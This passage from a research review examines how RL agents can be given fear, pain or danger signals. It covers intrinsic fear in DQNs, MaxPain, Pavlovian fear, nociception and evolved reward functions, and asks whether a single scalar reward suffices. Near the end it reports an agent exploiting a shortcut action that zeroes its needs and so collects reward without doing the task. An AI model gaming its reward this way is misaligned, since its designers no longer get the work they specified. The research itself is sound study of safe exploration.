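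The dopamine experiments are better evidence for a physical separation. Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum responded strongly to new cues from the start, while dopamine in the ventral striatum, another part of the same structure, did not respond until a cue had been paired with a reward. When Akiti and colleagues removed the tail signal, their mice spent more time near the object, so the attraction to it probably comes from somewhere else. But the tail of the striatum also responds to rewarding and neutral events, so its dopamine signal is not specific to danger.

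## What does a separate fear signal add?

A designer can give an agent a signal that does nothing but predict harm. In the door example, suppose this fear signal is 80 times the probability of a trap, q, and the agent subtracts it from the door's expected return. The agent then goes in if

20(1 − q) − 80q > 10, that is, if q < 0.1.

A risk-averse agent with α = 0.2 has the same cutoff, and so does a risk-neutral agent that believes traps are five times as likely as they are. An agent with no fear signal would also make the same choice if falling into the trap gave it a reward of −80, because the average penalty would be 80q.

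These agents behave differently when the reward changes. If the door gave 10 per step instead of 2, the agent with the fear signal or the plain penalty would enter at any q below 0.5, while the other two would enter only below 0.18. To keep the cutoff at 0.1, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 80 to 800. *ROSARL* (2023) deals with this problem without a separate fear signal. As its agent learns, it estimates how large the penalty should be and uses that estimate as its reward whenever it reaches an unsafe state such as lava.

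If an agent already knows q, a fear signal is just another way to write a penalty. A separate signal could still help an agent that has to estimate the danger and might forget what it learned.

### Forgetting a catastrophe

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied agents that forget dangers they have learned to avoid. The agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks that estimate the value of each action and train on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. When an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, it stops producing new examples of it. Once the old examples have dropped out of the buffer, nothing in the training data keeps the value estimates near the catastrophe low, and the agent can drift back into it.

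A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because the examples that contain the penalty disappear too. Keeping all past experience only delays the problem. If an agent has 100 catastrophes in its first 10,000 steps and none afterwards, they make up 1 per cent of its data at step 10,000 but only 0.01 per cent at step one million. An agent that stores its values in a table would not forget in this way.

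Lipton and colleagues built a simple task, Adventure Seeker, to show the failure. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves about 0.01 left or right at each step, with some random noise. The reward is the player's position, so it is higher further up the hill to the right, but going past either end makes the player fall off and ends the episode. The best policy is to move right when below some point and left when above it. A DQN quickly learned a good policy, partly because falling off cuts off all later reward. With further training, it collapsed into always moving right.

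### How intrinsic fear works

The proposed remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network called the fear model. Its output, F(s), estimates the probability that a catastrophe will follow state s within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After a catastrophe, the program puts the states within that radius into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode into a safe buffer. It then trains the fear model on equal numbers of states from the two buffers, labelled 1 for danger and 0 for safe. Examples stay in the danger buffer permanently, which is practical because catastrophes are rare.

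The agent's learning target becomes

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 40, a next state with an F of 0.25 lowers the target by 10. The program raises λ gradually from 0, which made training more stable.

Training the fear model on equal numbers of states from each buffer tends to exaggerate danger. Suppose 1 per cent of all states are dangerous, and a certain view is equally common among dangerous and safe states. The true probability that this view means danger is 1 per cent, but the fear model will estimate it at 50 per cent. The agent therefore acts partly on an inflated belief, as in the door example.

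In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 steps, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling off within 14 episodes, while the plain DQN kept falling off periodically. With the same radius in Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, some agents survived for millions of steps and others failed often. In the bad runs, the fear model reacted only in the last five steps, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore raised the radius to 20, and the agents then did far better than plain DQNs.

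Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, intrinsic fear led to higher scores and fewer deaths. In Freeway, the plain DQN never scored in the time allowed, but the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly. In Seaquest, that agent scored more than the plain DQN but died about as often. They suspect it was accepting deaths in exchange for points, which is possible because a large enough reward outweighs the subtracted penalty.

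Such a penalty can also distort the task by making useful but risky places unattractive. Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on this loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, then a policy that is best under the fear penalty loses at most λε in average reward per step. With the λ of 0.5 used for Atari and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01. With the λ of 40 used for Adventure Seeker, the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.025, because no policy can lose more than 1. They also showed that the extra loss from an imperfect fear model shrinks as the number of training examples grows.

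Lipton and colleagues tried to make a plain penalty work by training the DQN more often on stored catastrophes, but this did no better than the ordinary DQN. They conclude that the agent needs to learn about the states that lead up to a catastrophe. The result supports using a separate fear model with neural networks, although it is only one comparison on small tasks.

The agent learns its fear from the catastrophes it experiences, and its designer has to supply only a way to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened. Intrinsic fear can therefore stop an agent from repeating a fatal mistake in the next episode, but it doesn't protect an agent that can't start again after its first catastrophe.

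### Fear from shown examples

People learn to fear many things that have never hurt them, often because a parent warns them. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to give an agent this kind of fear. They used Sidewalk, a simulated 3D environment where the agent has to walk along a pavement to a goal. Stepping into the road ends the episode but carries no penalty. The agent also almost never finds the goal, so it has no reward to lose by dying and does not learn caution from it.

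The researchers recorded 38 short sequences in which the agent took three steps towards the road, and 38 in which it moved in other directions. They trained a network with an external memory to tell the two kinds apart. While the agent explored, the network compared the agent's last three views with what it had stored and estimated how likely they were to show dangerous behaviour. If the estimate was above a threshold, the agent received a negative intrinsic reward.

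Sanchez and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.25 to 0.95. The higher the threshold, the more closely something must resemble the examples to be penalised. They also tested an earlier version of the method that judged danger from a single image. The table shows averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes, with at most 150 steps per episode.

| Agent | Steps per episode | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
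| No fear (PPO) | 115.1 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 60.8 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | 0.001 |

When the fear signal was based on single images, the agent died sooner. The signal added a small negative reward at every step, so the agent could lose less reward by ending the episode early. Basing the signal on whole sequences avoided this problem. With this signal, agents lasted 12 to 18 per cent longer than the agent without fear at the two lower thresholds, but slightly less long at the highest.

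With a threshold of 0.25, the agent sometimes avoided anything that resembled danger. Sanchez and colleagues compare this to generalised anxiety disorder, in which people may learn to fear irrelevant features of a threat and so feel constantly at risk. The comparison is loose. They expected the lowest threshold to give the longest episodes, but the middle one did. They attribute this to the lowest-threshold agent reaching the goal more consistently, which ends an episode early.

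None of the agents solved the task. Their average reward was close to 0, compared with 0.77 for an earlier method that started from a known good policy. Sanchez and colleagues attribute the failure partly to poor exploration by PPO, the learning algorithm. The fear signal can't make up for this because it only carries information about where not to go, not where the goal is.

The experiment did not compare taught fear with a plain penalty for stepping into the road. A penalty would be much simpler, but the agent would have to step into the road to learn from it. The main argument for taught fear is that, in principle, it can protect an agent on its first encounter with a danger. But the agents in this experiment had 1,000 episodes and died many times, so the results don't show how well it would work for an agent with only one life. The teacher must also know the danger already and have a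 safe way to record examples of approaching it.

### Separate learners for reward and pain

In MaxPain, an algorithm that Elfwing and Seymour (2017) proposed in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, one learner predicts rewards and another predicts punishments. The reward learner uses the best action available in the next state, as in ordinary Q-learning. The pain learner uses the worst one:

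pain target = punishment + γ min Q₋(s′, a′)

The punishment is zero or negative, and Q₋ is the pain learner's estimate. The agent combines the reward and pain estimates, preferring actions with high reward values and avoiding those with very negative pain values.

*Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (Wang and Uchibe, 2024) uses a 9 × 9 maze to show what the worst-case rule adds. The only reward or punishment is −0.1 for hitting a wall. The best-case rule gives every state a value of 0, because the agent can always avoid hitting a wall. The worst-case rule assumes that the agent will walk to the nearest wall and hit it forever. With γ = 0.9, a state beside a wall is then worth −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1, a state one step farther away is worth −0.9, and a state two steps farther away is worth −0.81.

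An ordinary learner with a plain penalty therefore avoids the wall only at the last moment, when one of its actions would cause a collision. The pain learner's values fall as the agent approaches the wall, so it has a reason to keep its distance. This is useful early in training, when the agent still makes many random moves. But an ordinary learner would also keep its distance if its moves sometimes slipped, since even the best action beside a wall would then carry some risk. Worst-case learning produces this caution whether or not moves can slip.

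Elfwing and Seymour found that MaxPain made early exploration much safer in a grid world and in a version of Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. But in Wang and Uchibe's maze, an agent that learned only from pain eventually stayed in two safe positions for long periods, because it got no reward for doing anything else.

Pain learners also have a version of the forgetting problem. As the agent gets better at avoiding pain, it collects less of the data that the pain learner needs. Wang and Uchibe address this with two replay buffers, an approach similar to Lipton and colleagues' danger buffer. They sort each experience by how likely a pain-seeking policy would have been to take that action, compared with a reward-seeking one.

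*Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026) lets the two learners influence each other. In earlier versions, the two learned separately and were combined only when the agent chose an action. Now the reward learner stays close to the pain-avoiding policy unless the extra reward justifies departing from it, and the pain learner concentrates on what a reward-seeking agent is likely to do. In simulated mazes where a wheeled robot received 5 for reaching the goal and −0.5 for each collision, the new method learned somewhat more slowly at first than its predecessor, but its collision rate was more stable.

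A DQN trained on the single combined reward took the longest routes and had the most collisions. Soft Q-learning also uses a single reward, but it had far fewer collisions than the DQN when it averaged over possible next actions instead of taking the best one. It still took longer routes than the methods with two learners. Much of the gain in safety can thus come from how an agent estimates future rewards, without a separate pain signal. Two learners aren't always better. *A Story of Two Streams* (2019), which proposes a different way to separate reward and punishment, reports that MaxPain performed poorly on a game-playing task.

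### Pavlovian fear

Animals have something like two learning systems. In instrumental learning, an animal learns which actions lead to good or bad results. *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* describes Pavlovian conditioning as learning to respond reflexively to a neutral cue that has been paired with something important, such as a threat. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked whether a separate Pavlovian fear system could make exploration safer.

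In their model, the instrumental system learns Q(s, a) from rewards and punishments together. The fear system learns only how much punishment to expect in each state, Vₚ(s), and uses it to favour withdrawal. The preference for an action is

(1 − ω)Q(s, a) + ωVₚ(s) if the action is a withdrawal,

(1 − ω)Q(s, a) otherwise,

where ω is the influence of fear. Suppose approaching something has a Q of 1, withdrawing has a Q of 0.2, and Vₚ is 1. With ω = 0.1, the preference is 0.9 for approaching and 0.28 for withdrawing, so the agent probably approaches. With ω = 0.5, the preferences are 0.5 and 0.6, and it probably withdraws.

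The influence of fear, ω, can be fixed or depend on uncertainty. In the flexible version, ω is proportional to a running average of the size of the agent's recent prediction errors, up to a maximum of 1. The agent is therefore more cautious when these errors are large, and becomes bolder as its predictions improve.

Mahajan and colleagues tested this in a grid world where the goal gives a reward of 1 and painful states give −0.1. A fixed ω of 0.5 reduced total pain over 1,000 episodes, but the agent needed more steps to reach the goal. With ω = 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures because it spent too long avoiding pain instead of pursuing the goal. The flexible version had almost as little pain as ω = 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. However, the researchers tuned its settings separately for each environment and claim only that some settings improve the tradeoff.

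The flexible ω settled at 0.42 instead of falling to 0, because one move in ten went in the wrong direction no matter how much the agent learned. The measure can't distinguish this aleatoric uncertainty from a lack of knowledge. An agent in a noisy but harmless environment would also keep a high ω, but this would have little effect if Vₚ were close to 0.

Too much fear can also keep an agent from finding a larger reward. In a T-shaped maze, the left arm held a reward of 0.1, and the right arm held a reward of 1 behind a painful patch with a penalty of at least 0.5. An agent without fear went to each side about equally often. Agents with a higher fixed ω learned less about the larger reward, much as the timid mice in Shen and Dayan's model learned too little about the harmless object.

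In these simulations, fear is partly innate and partly learned by being hurt. The agent starts out knowing which actions count as withdrawal because the researchers first trained it on the same maze with only punishments, to stand in for evolution. But Vₚ and ω both start at 0, so fear has no effect until the agent has been hurt. The innate part determines how the agent responds to a known danger but doesn't warn it about a new one.

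### Shocks from virtual jellyfish

Mahajan and colleagues also looked for flexible fear in 28 people wearing virtual-reality headsets. On each of 240 trials, a person saw a jellyfish in one of four colours and either touched it or pulled back. Touching was the right response to one colour, and pulling back was right for another. The right response led to a painful shock 20 per cent of the time, and the wrong one 80 per cent. For the first 120 trials, the other two colours gave a shock half the time whatever the person did. After that, they followed the same rules as the first two.

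If fear depends on uncertainty, people should have been more inclined to pull back in the first half of the experiment. They learned the task, receiving 89 shocks on average instead of the 120 expected from guessing, but direct tests of their choices and reaction times found no significant effect of this kind. The evidence comes from comparing models. A model with a flexible ω predicted people's choices better than one with a fixed ω, and it also did better when reaction times were included. The largest improvement came from adding a constant preference, which for most people favoured touching the jellyfish.

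This is modest support for flexible fear. Uncertainty only decreased during the experiment, so people might have become less fearful simply because time passed. Mahajan and colleagues say a stricter test would include jellyfish that become less predictable.

They also acknowledge that an agent with a single learning system might behave the same way if it were more sensitive to punishment. They think a separate system adds a memory of punishment that later rewards can't erase. If crossing a painful patch costs 0.5 and always leads to a reward of 1, a single estimate (ignoring discounting) records a gain of 0.5, while the fear system still records a punishment of 0.5. That memory would be valuable if damage added up until the agent broke, but in the T-maze it kept the agent away from the better reward.

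### Pain in an agent with one body

In *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, Maass (2026) considers an agent that gets only one body and can't tell in advance how fast that body will wear out. Nociception is the sensing of bodily damage. The designer sets the agent's program before its life begins, and only its memory changes afterwards. At each step, the agent chooses the mix of activities that earns the most while keeping the pain it expects below a fixed limit.

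The main example is a simulation of 2,000 floor layers whose knees wear out at different rates. Some tasks pay better but damage the knee more.

| How the worker treats the knee | Age when the career ends | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Works at full effort | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Spares the knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |
| Feels pain, remembers it and changes tasks | 59.6 | 36.1 |

Feeling and remembering pain lengthened 69 per cent of careers and shortened none, compared with working at full effort. Sparing the knee from the start gave the longest career, but the worker would have to know beforehand which tasks are gentlest.

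Memory provided most of the benefit. Workers who felt pain but forgot it after a day gained only about one of the 4.4 extra years. A task hurts only while the worker is doing it, so a worker who forgets the pain stops, feels better and goes back. Any task that doesn't hurt at the moment looks harmless to such a worker. Maass compares this to the optimism that leads agents like R-MAX to try unknown actions. Lipton and colleagues' agents went back to the cliff for a similar reason, although they forgot because of how their networks trained.

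Pain is less useful to an agent that already has good innate knowledge. When Maass trained an agent on many simulated bodies first, adding the pain signal gave it only 0.65 more years and reduced its output by 0.54, because it had already learned roughly when to ease off. In another simulation, a care robot stayed in service for 323 months with the pain signal instead of 51, but remembering the pain shortened its service life by 34 months. Maass concludes that a pain signal is worthwhile only when an individual can't predict the threat, can avoid it with little loss, and would be badly harmed by ignoring it.

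A plain penalty on felt pain could carry the same information as Maass's fixed limit. Maass prefers the limit because it can be calculated from the load at which tissue starts to fail, whereas someone would have to choose the size of a penalty. Either way, the ability to feel damage is innate, and the agent learns which activities cause damage by being hurt. This works for a knee, which hurts for years before it fails, but not for the trap behind the door, which causes no pain until the agent is already inside.

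## Would selection for lifetime success build in a danger term?

If an agent has only one life and a trap causes no pain beforehand, any warning has to come from outside that life. Natural selection could supply it in animals, because individuals that walk into traps leave fewer descendants. A designer can imitate this by running an agent for a whole lifetime with each of many reward functions and keeping the one that leads to the most success. The selected reward function may or may not include a penalty for danger.

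### Fitness and reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, set out a framework for this kind of search. Fitness is the standard by which evolution or a designer judges a whole life, such as the number of offspring. Reward is the number the agent learns from at each step. The best reward function is

r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)].

Here h is the history of an agent's life in an environment picked at random, r is the agent's reward function, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. The expectation E averages over the environments and over chance events within them. The agent learns only from r.

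The most obvious reward is fitness itself, for example 1 for each child. If this reward is among the candidates, the best candidate will do at least as well, and it may do better because a life can be too short to learn much from rare successes. Singh and colleagues expected the best reward to reflect what is the same in every environment, leaving the agent to learn what differs.

### Boxes that stay empty for half a life

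Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested this in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, using a 6 × 6 grid with two boxes in randomly chosen corners. To eat, the agent has to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, while the box is half-open. Fitness is the number of meals. In one version the agent lives for 20,000 steps, but the boxes contain no food for the first 10,000. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend only on hunger and the state of the boxes.

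| Situation | Best reward | Best reward based on eating alone |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, any other case | −0.05 | −0.01 |

With the best reward, opening a box briefly reduces the agent's penalty from 0.05 to 0.01. The agent therefore learns to find and open the boxes while they are still empty, so it can eat as soon as food appears. With a reward based on eating alone, it has to learn most of this after step 10,000.

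Both rewards slightly penalize hunger. With γ = 0.99, a reward of −0.01 on every step is worth −1 in the long run, so the agent's initial value estimates, which start near 0, are optimistic. The penalty therefore has little to do with avoiding starvation. The search arrived at optimistic initial values, which make sense in a world where nothing can hurt the agent.

### A penalty for thirst

An aversion did emerge in an experiment in the 2009 paper. Food was in one corner of a grid and water in another. Only eating added to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The agent lived for 75,000 steps, and the researchers tried 3,240 reward functions.

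Every reward function that beat the best one based on eating alone also punished thirst. The best overall gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was thirsty and −0.01 if it was not, a thirst penalty of 0.04. Only a narrow range of penalties helped. When the penalty was too large, the agent stayed hydrated but didn't eat often enough.

The agent still had to learn where the water was, because that varied between environments. The link between thirst and failed meals was the same in all of them, so it could become part of the reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes a similar idea in biology. Homeostatic theories hold that reward comes from an organism's need to keep its essential variables within safe limits.

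Thirst is a mild danger, however. The agent could always recover by drinking, and it experienced thirst thousands of times. The reward functions also could depend only on hunger and thirst, so the search could not have produced a fear of a place or an object.

### A reward that makes up for the agent's limits

Another experiment in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* shows why a reward other than fitness can help. A simulated bird looks for a worm at the ends of three corridors. It can't see the worm from a distance, and each time it eats one, a new worm appears at the end of another corridor. The bird plans as if what it currently sees were all it needed to know, so it doesn't keep track of where it has already looked.

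The researchers gave it a reward with two parts:

reward = β₁ × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. When rewarded only for eating, the bird got stuck and ate about one worm in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate 61. The best reward had β₁ = 0.147 and β₂ = 0.989, and with it the bird ate 409. The large weight on actions it had not taken recently made it search the corridors systematically, which partly made up for its poor memory.

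Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied such limits. In one experiment the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Reaching the worm took at most eight steps of planning. When the bird could plan 1 to 7 steps ahead, adding the reward for actions not taken recently usually helped, and in some cases it helped as much as at least two extra steps of planning. When the bird could plan 8 or more steps ahead, the plain reward for eating was already optimal.

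From this, Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's goal. They did not prove it, but if an agent already finds the behaviour with the highest expected fitness, no other reward can improve on that. Singh and colleagues quote a similar argument from Samuelson and Swinkels about human desires. Someone who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by wanting only descendants, but anyone else may leave more by also wanting food and sex.

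The conjecture agrees with the caterpillar example, in which a perfect planner with an accurate prior needed no separate penalty for danger, but only if "without limits" includes knowing how common spiders are.

### The Dark Room

In another of Sorg and colleagues' experiments, the bird's location sensor could not tell apart two squares in the middle of the grid, called the dark room. The bird therefore could not learn to cross the room and kept going in and out on the same side. The best reward combined eating, a bonus for actions the bird had rarely taken, and a penalty for how badly its model predicted what happened next.

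The best weights were 0.267 for eating, 0.047 for rarely taken actions and −0.963 for prediction failures. With these weights, the bird walked around the dark room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 when its only reward was for eating. The best route around the room gave 0.0903. The same weights worked well in a different grid, where a fan blew the bird away from the worm.

The failure term averages recent errors before squaring them, so chance errors mostly cancel out and the term penalises a faulty model more than random noise. The result is one of the few in which a search selected both an attraction to novelty and a separate aversion. However, the researchers had put both terms into the search, and the dark room wasted time but did no harm.

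The failure term also acts too late to serve as a fear of the unknown. It starts at 0 for places the bird has never been, where the novelty bonus is highest. A new place therefore attracts the bird at first and repels it only after the bird's predictions have repeatedly failed, so a deadly place would kill the bird while it was still attracted.

### Dangers that kill on first contact

None of these experiments included a hazard that kills. The door example shows what selection would favour if there were one.

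Suppose each agent lives for ten steps and meets one door, which is a trap in 30 per cent of cases. Fitness is the total reward the agent collects. A red mark appears on 90 per cent of traps and 10 per cent of safe doors. No agent can learn what the mark means, because the only way to find out is to go in.

- Agents that enter every door average 14.
- Agents that avoid every door get 10.
- Agents that avoid only doors with a red mark average 16.

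The last figure comes from two cases. When the door has a mark (34 per cent of doors), the agent takes the path and gets 10. When the door is unmarked and safe (63 per cent), it gets 20. The remaining 3 per cent are unmarked traps.

Selection would therefore favour an aversion to red marks. The penalty has to come before the harm, for example when the agent gets close enough to see the mark. The mark must also mean the same thing in most lifetimes. If it were equally common on traps and safe doors, avoiding it would only lower fitness.

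If the reward could depend on novelty but not on marks, the search could only choose between avoiding all new doors and avoiding none. The framework maximises average fitness rather than the chance of survival, so the search would choose to avoid none, which gives an average fitness of 14 instead of 10 but kills 30 per cent of the agents. It would choose to avoid new doors only if more than half of all doors were traps.

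Miller and colleagues found greater neophobia in migratory birds, which would fit this reasoning because these birds also have less time to benefit from a discovery before they move on. But a comparison between species cannot show whether the birds inherit a penalty, a belief or simply a habit of keeping their distance.

### A reward or a reflex

Selection could protect an agent without changing its reward, either by giving marked doors a low initial value or by making the agent turn away from red marks automatically. Singh and colleagues' agents started with value estimates close to 0 whatever their reward function, so the researchers' search could not find either solution.

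Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that an animal that learns needs at least one innate way to judge results. If it had to learn how to judge them, it would need an earlier standard to learn from, and so on without end. The argument does not apply to fixed reflexes, which need no evaluation. It shows that a learner needs some innate evaluation, but not that this evaluation needs a separate term for danger.

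An innate aversion is more useful than a reflex when the right response varies. In the thirst experiment, no fixed sequence of moves would have led to water in every environment. The penalty gave the agent something to avoid, and the agent learned the route. If the right response is always to back off, a reflex works just as well.

Batali and Grundy simulated populations of small neural networks in three worlds, each with 16 states and four actions. Each state added 1, 0 or −1 to an agent's fitness. In some cases the populations evolved evaluations accurate enough to guide learning. The evaluations also tended to distort the world systematically, often in ways that improved behaviour. An evolved fear could therefore be exaggerated and still be useful. In one of the worlds, though, an agent could undo any action by repeating it, so it could always leave a bad state.

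Batali and Grundy describe an earlier simulation by Ackley and Littman in which agents could die. Each agent had one evolved network that chose its actions and another that evaluated the results and trained the first. The evaluating network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, which also determined whether the agent died or reproduced. Batali and Grundy consider this task fairly simple because the inputs already show what matters for fitness. Such an agent can learn to avoid whatever lowers its health, as long as the damage is gradual.

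### Many episodes in one life

Later methods mostly adjusted the reward function gradually instead of searching by trial and error. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), each simulated life begins with a new task and an agent with a random policy. As the agent learns from the current reward function, the program calculates how a small change to that function would have affected the agent's success over its life, then adjusts the function to increase that success.

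A reward function learned this way could penalise objects that are harmful in every life, while leaving the agent to test those that are harmful only in some. But a life here consists of many episodes, and a fatal mistake ends only one of them, which changes what selection favours.

Suppose the agent at the door starts again after every ten steps and always finds the same door. An agent without an aversion enters the first time. If it falls into a trap, it remembers and takes the path from then on. An agent with the aversion never opens a marked door. The table shows the average total reward for each agent.

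| Episodes in a life | No aversion | Aversion to red marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 48 | 48.6 |
| 4 | 65 | 64.9 |
| 100 | 1,697 | 1,630 |

With four or more episodes, the aversion lowers fitness. Whenever the mark is misleading, the averse agent loses a good door for its whole life, while an agent without the aversion loses only one episode when it falls into a trap. In this example, free restarts therefore reverse the pressure for caution. A search that used them would select the bolder agent even if the designer planned to deploy it where falls are permanent.

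The result depends on the door staying the same across episodes. If every episode had a new door, the aversion would be worth 2 per episode until the agent learned what the mark meant. With restarts, it could learn this after a few falls, so it would still have little need for an innate aversion.

### A shortcut the search never saw

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested whether a searched reward still works when the environment changes. The agent had four simulated needs, each of which fell when a certain event happened: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or opening or closing a door. The reward was the fall in the total drive,

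V = Σ wₖhₖ²,

where hₖ is the level of need k, which starts at 0.5, and wₖ is its weight. The weights could range from −1 to 1, so the search was free to choose aversions.

An evolutionary search tried 120 reward functions on two tasks in which the agent had to pick up keys and open doors. The best function it found gave positive weights to all four events. The best function from a random search of the same size had one slightly negative weight, for dropping things, which reduced the agent's reward by at most about 0.003 per drop. Nothing in these tasks injured the agent, so there was no reason for a stronger aversion to emerge.

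Metoyer then trained new agents on a third task that neither search had used. The score is the average success rate over training.

| Reward added to the task reward | Score on the new task |
|---|---|
| None | 0.004 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.064 |
| Winner of the random search | 0.298 |
| Winner of the evolutionary search | 0.457 |
| Hand-designed, told which key and door events matter | 0.768 |

The evolved reward was therefore useful beyond the tasks that had shaped it, although the designer's specific knowledge was worth more.

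Next, Metoyer gave the agent an action that set all its needs to zero without penalty. The episode continued afterwards, but the agent could collect the reward without doing anything useful. Taking this action at the start gave a reward of 0.64, the most that the needs could provide in a whole episode. On one of the original tasks, the score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, well below the 0.286 that agents reached with the task reward alone. Once the agent had taken the action early on, picking up the key or opening the door no longer earned extra reward, so the evolved reward stopped guiding the agent towards them.

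The same problem would apply to physical dangers, although the shortcut was not one. Metoyer concludes that "a selection environment can only select against failures it contains" and recommends including the exploits a designer can foresee. For a danger term, the search must therefore include deadly hazards that end the agent's whole life. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly proposes adding constraints found in nature, such as limited energy, to artificial environments.

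Metoyer reports that Ma and colleagues had a language model write reward functions as code and improved them through evolutionary search, and that the results beat expert-written rewards on most of their tasks. A language model could supply knowledge about danger, such as the fact that people avoid cliffs, without any simulated agent having to die to learn it. But if the search then scores each reward in an environment where agents can restart without penalty, it may discard that caution because caution slows the agent down.

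## Can one reward number carry both novelty and danger?

An exploration bonus and a danger penalty are usually added together, and the agent learns from the total. People who say danger needs a separate signal can mean quite different things.

They may mean that the reward needs an input about danger as well as one about novelty. The wind-up toy and the unexploded shell support this, because no function of novelty alone can tell them apart, but a designer can still add the two inputs together. They may instead mean that the agent needs a separate learner to predict harm, such as Lipton and colleagues' fear model. That model's output also went into a sum, as did the outputs of the separate value heads in RND. A single sum is ruled out only if they are making a stronger claim, that danger needs its own place in the objective so that no amount of novelty can make up for too much danger.

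### The case for one number

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can describe any goal as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, and between gambles over histories. They proved that a reward depending only on the latest step can represent these preferences if and only if five axioms hold:

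- Completeness: the goal ranks any two options or counts them as equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ, which depends only on that step.

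The value of a history is then the reward for its first step plus γ times the value of the rest. γ can differ between steps, so it can be 0 where an episode ends.

Continuity matters most for danger. It requires some chance of a trap at which the agent is indifferent between the door and the safe path. This chance is 50 per cent for the plain agent and 10 per cent for an agent that loses 80 by falling into a trap. Continuity therefore rules out any outcome so bad that the agent would refuse even the smallest chance of it. This seems reasonable for people, who accept a tiny risk of death when they drive to a shop.

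### Goals that do not fit

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because an agent rarely finds the best one in a complex task. If only the best policy mattered, and it were a fixed rule without randomness, some reward could always single it out. They proved that, under this requirement, one reward can replace several only if the goal is a weighted sum of them. A single reward therefore cannot express "maximise reward, but keep safety above a threshold", except in trivial cases, such as when every policy is safe enough.

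Many risk-averse goals can't be expressed as a single reward either. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. An agent that maximised the average square root of its total reward would have this preference, since √5 is 2.24 and half of √11 is 1.66. But they proved that, when γ is at least 0.5, if two rewards rank all histories in the same order, the total of one must be a straight-line function of the total of the other. The square root is not a straight-line function, so no second reward can have the square root of the first total as its own total.

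Defenders of a single reward number can reply that the agent only needs to remember more. If the state includes the total reward so far, and we ignore discounting, the designer can reward each step with the increase in the square root of that total. A reward of 5 then counts as 2.24 when the total is 0 and as 1 when the total is 4. Bowling and colleagues similarly say that adding information to the state resolves their example of a risk-sensitive goal, in which the best action depends on what the agent received earlier. The shortfall method for CVaR also relied on a running total.

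Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no suitable reward in a given environment. They also give efficient algorithms that check whether a suitable reward exists and construct it if it does.

The instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state" is harder to express as a reward, and it comes close to a ban on traps. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal because they concern what the agent could do, whether or not it does. An ordinary reward can express the task in any one known environment, for instance by penalising every state with no way back, but no single reward expresses it in all environments. An exploring agent doesn't yet know which states have a way back, so its designer would have to find the traps before writing the reward.

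### Hunger, pain and lethal limits

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) responds to an essay by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, which argues that maximising one reward is enough to produce intelligence. Silver and colleagues say that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of goals, and that solving the general problem of maximising one reward also solves its special cases. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They add that a single number cannot represent some priorities, such as comparing options by safety first and considering reward only to break ties.

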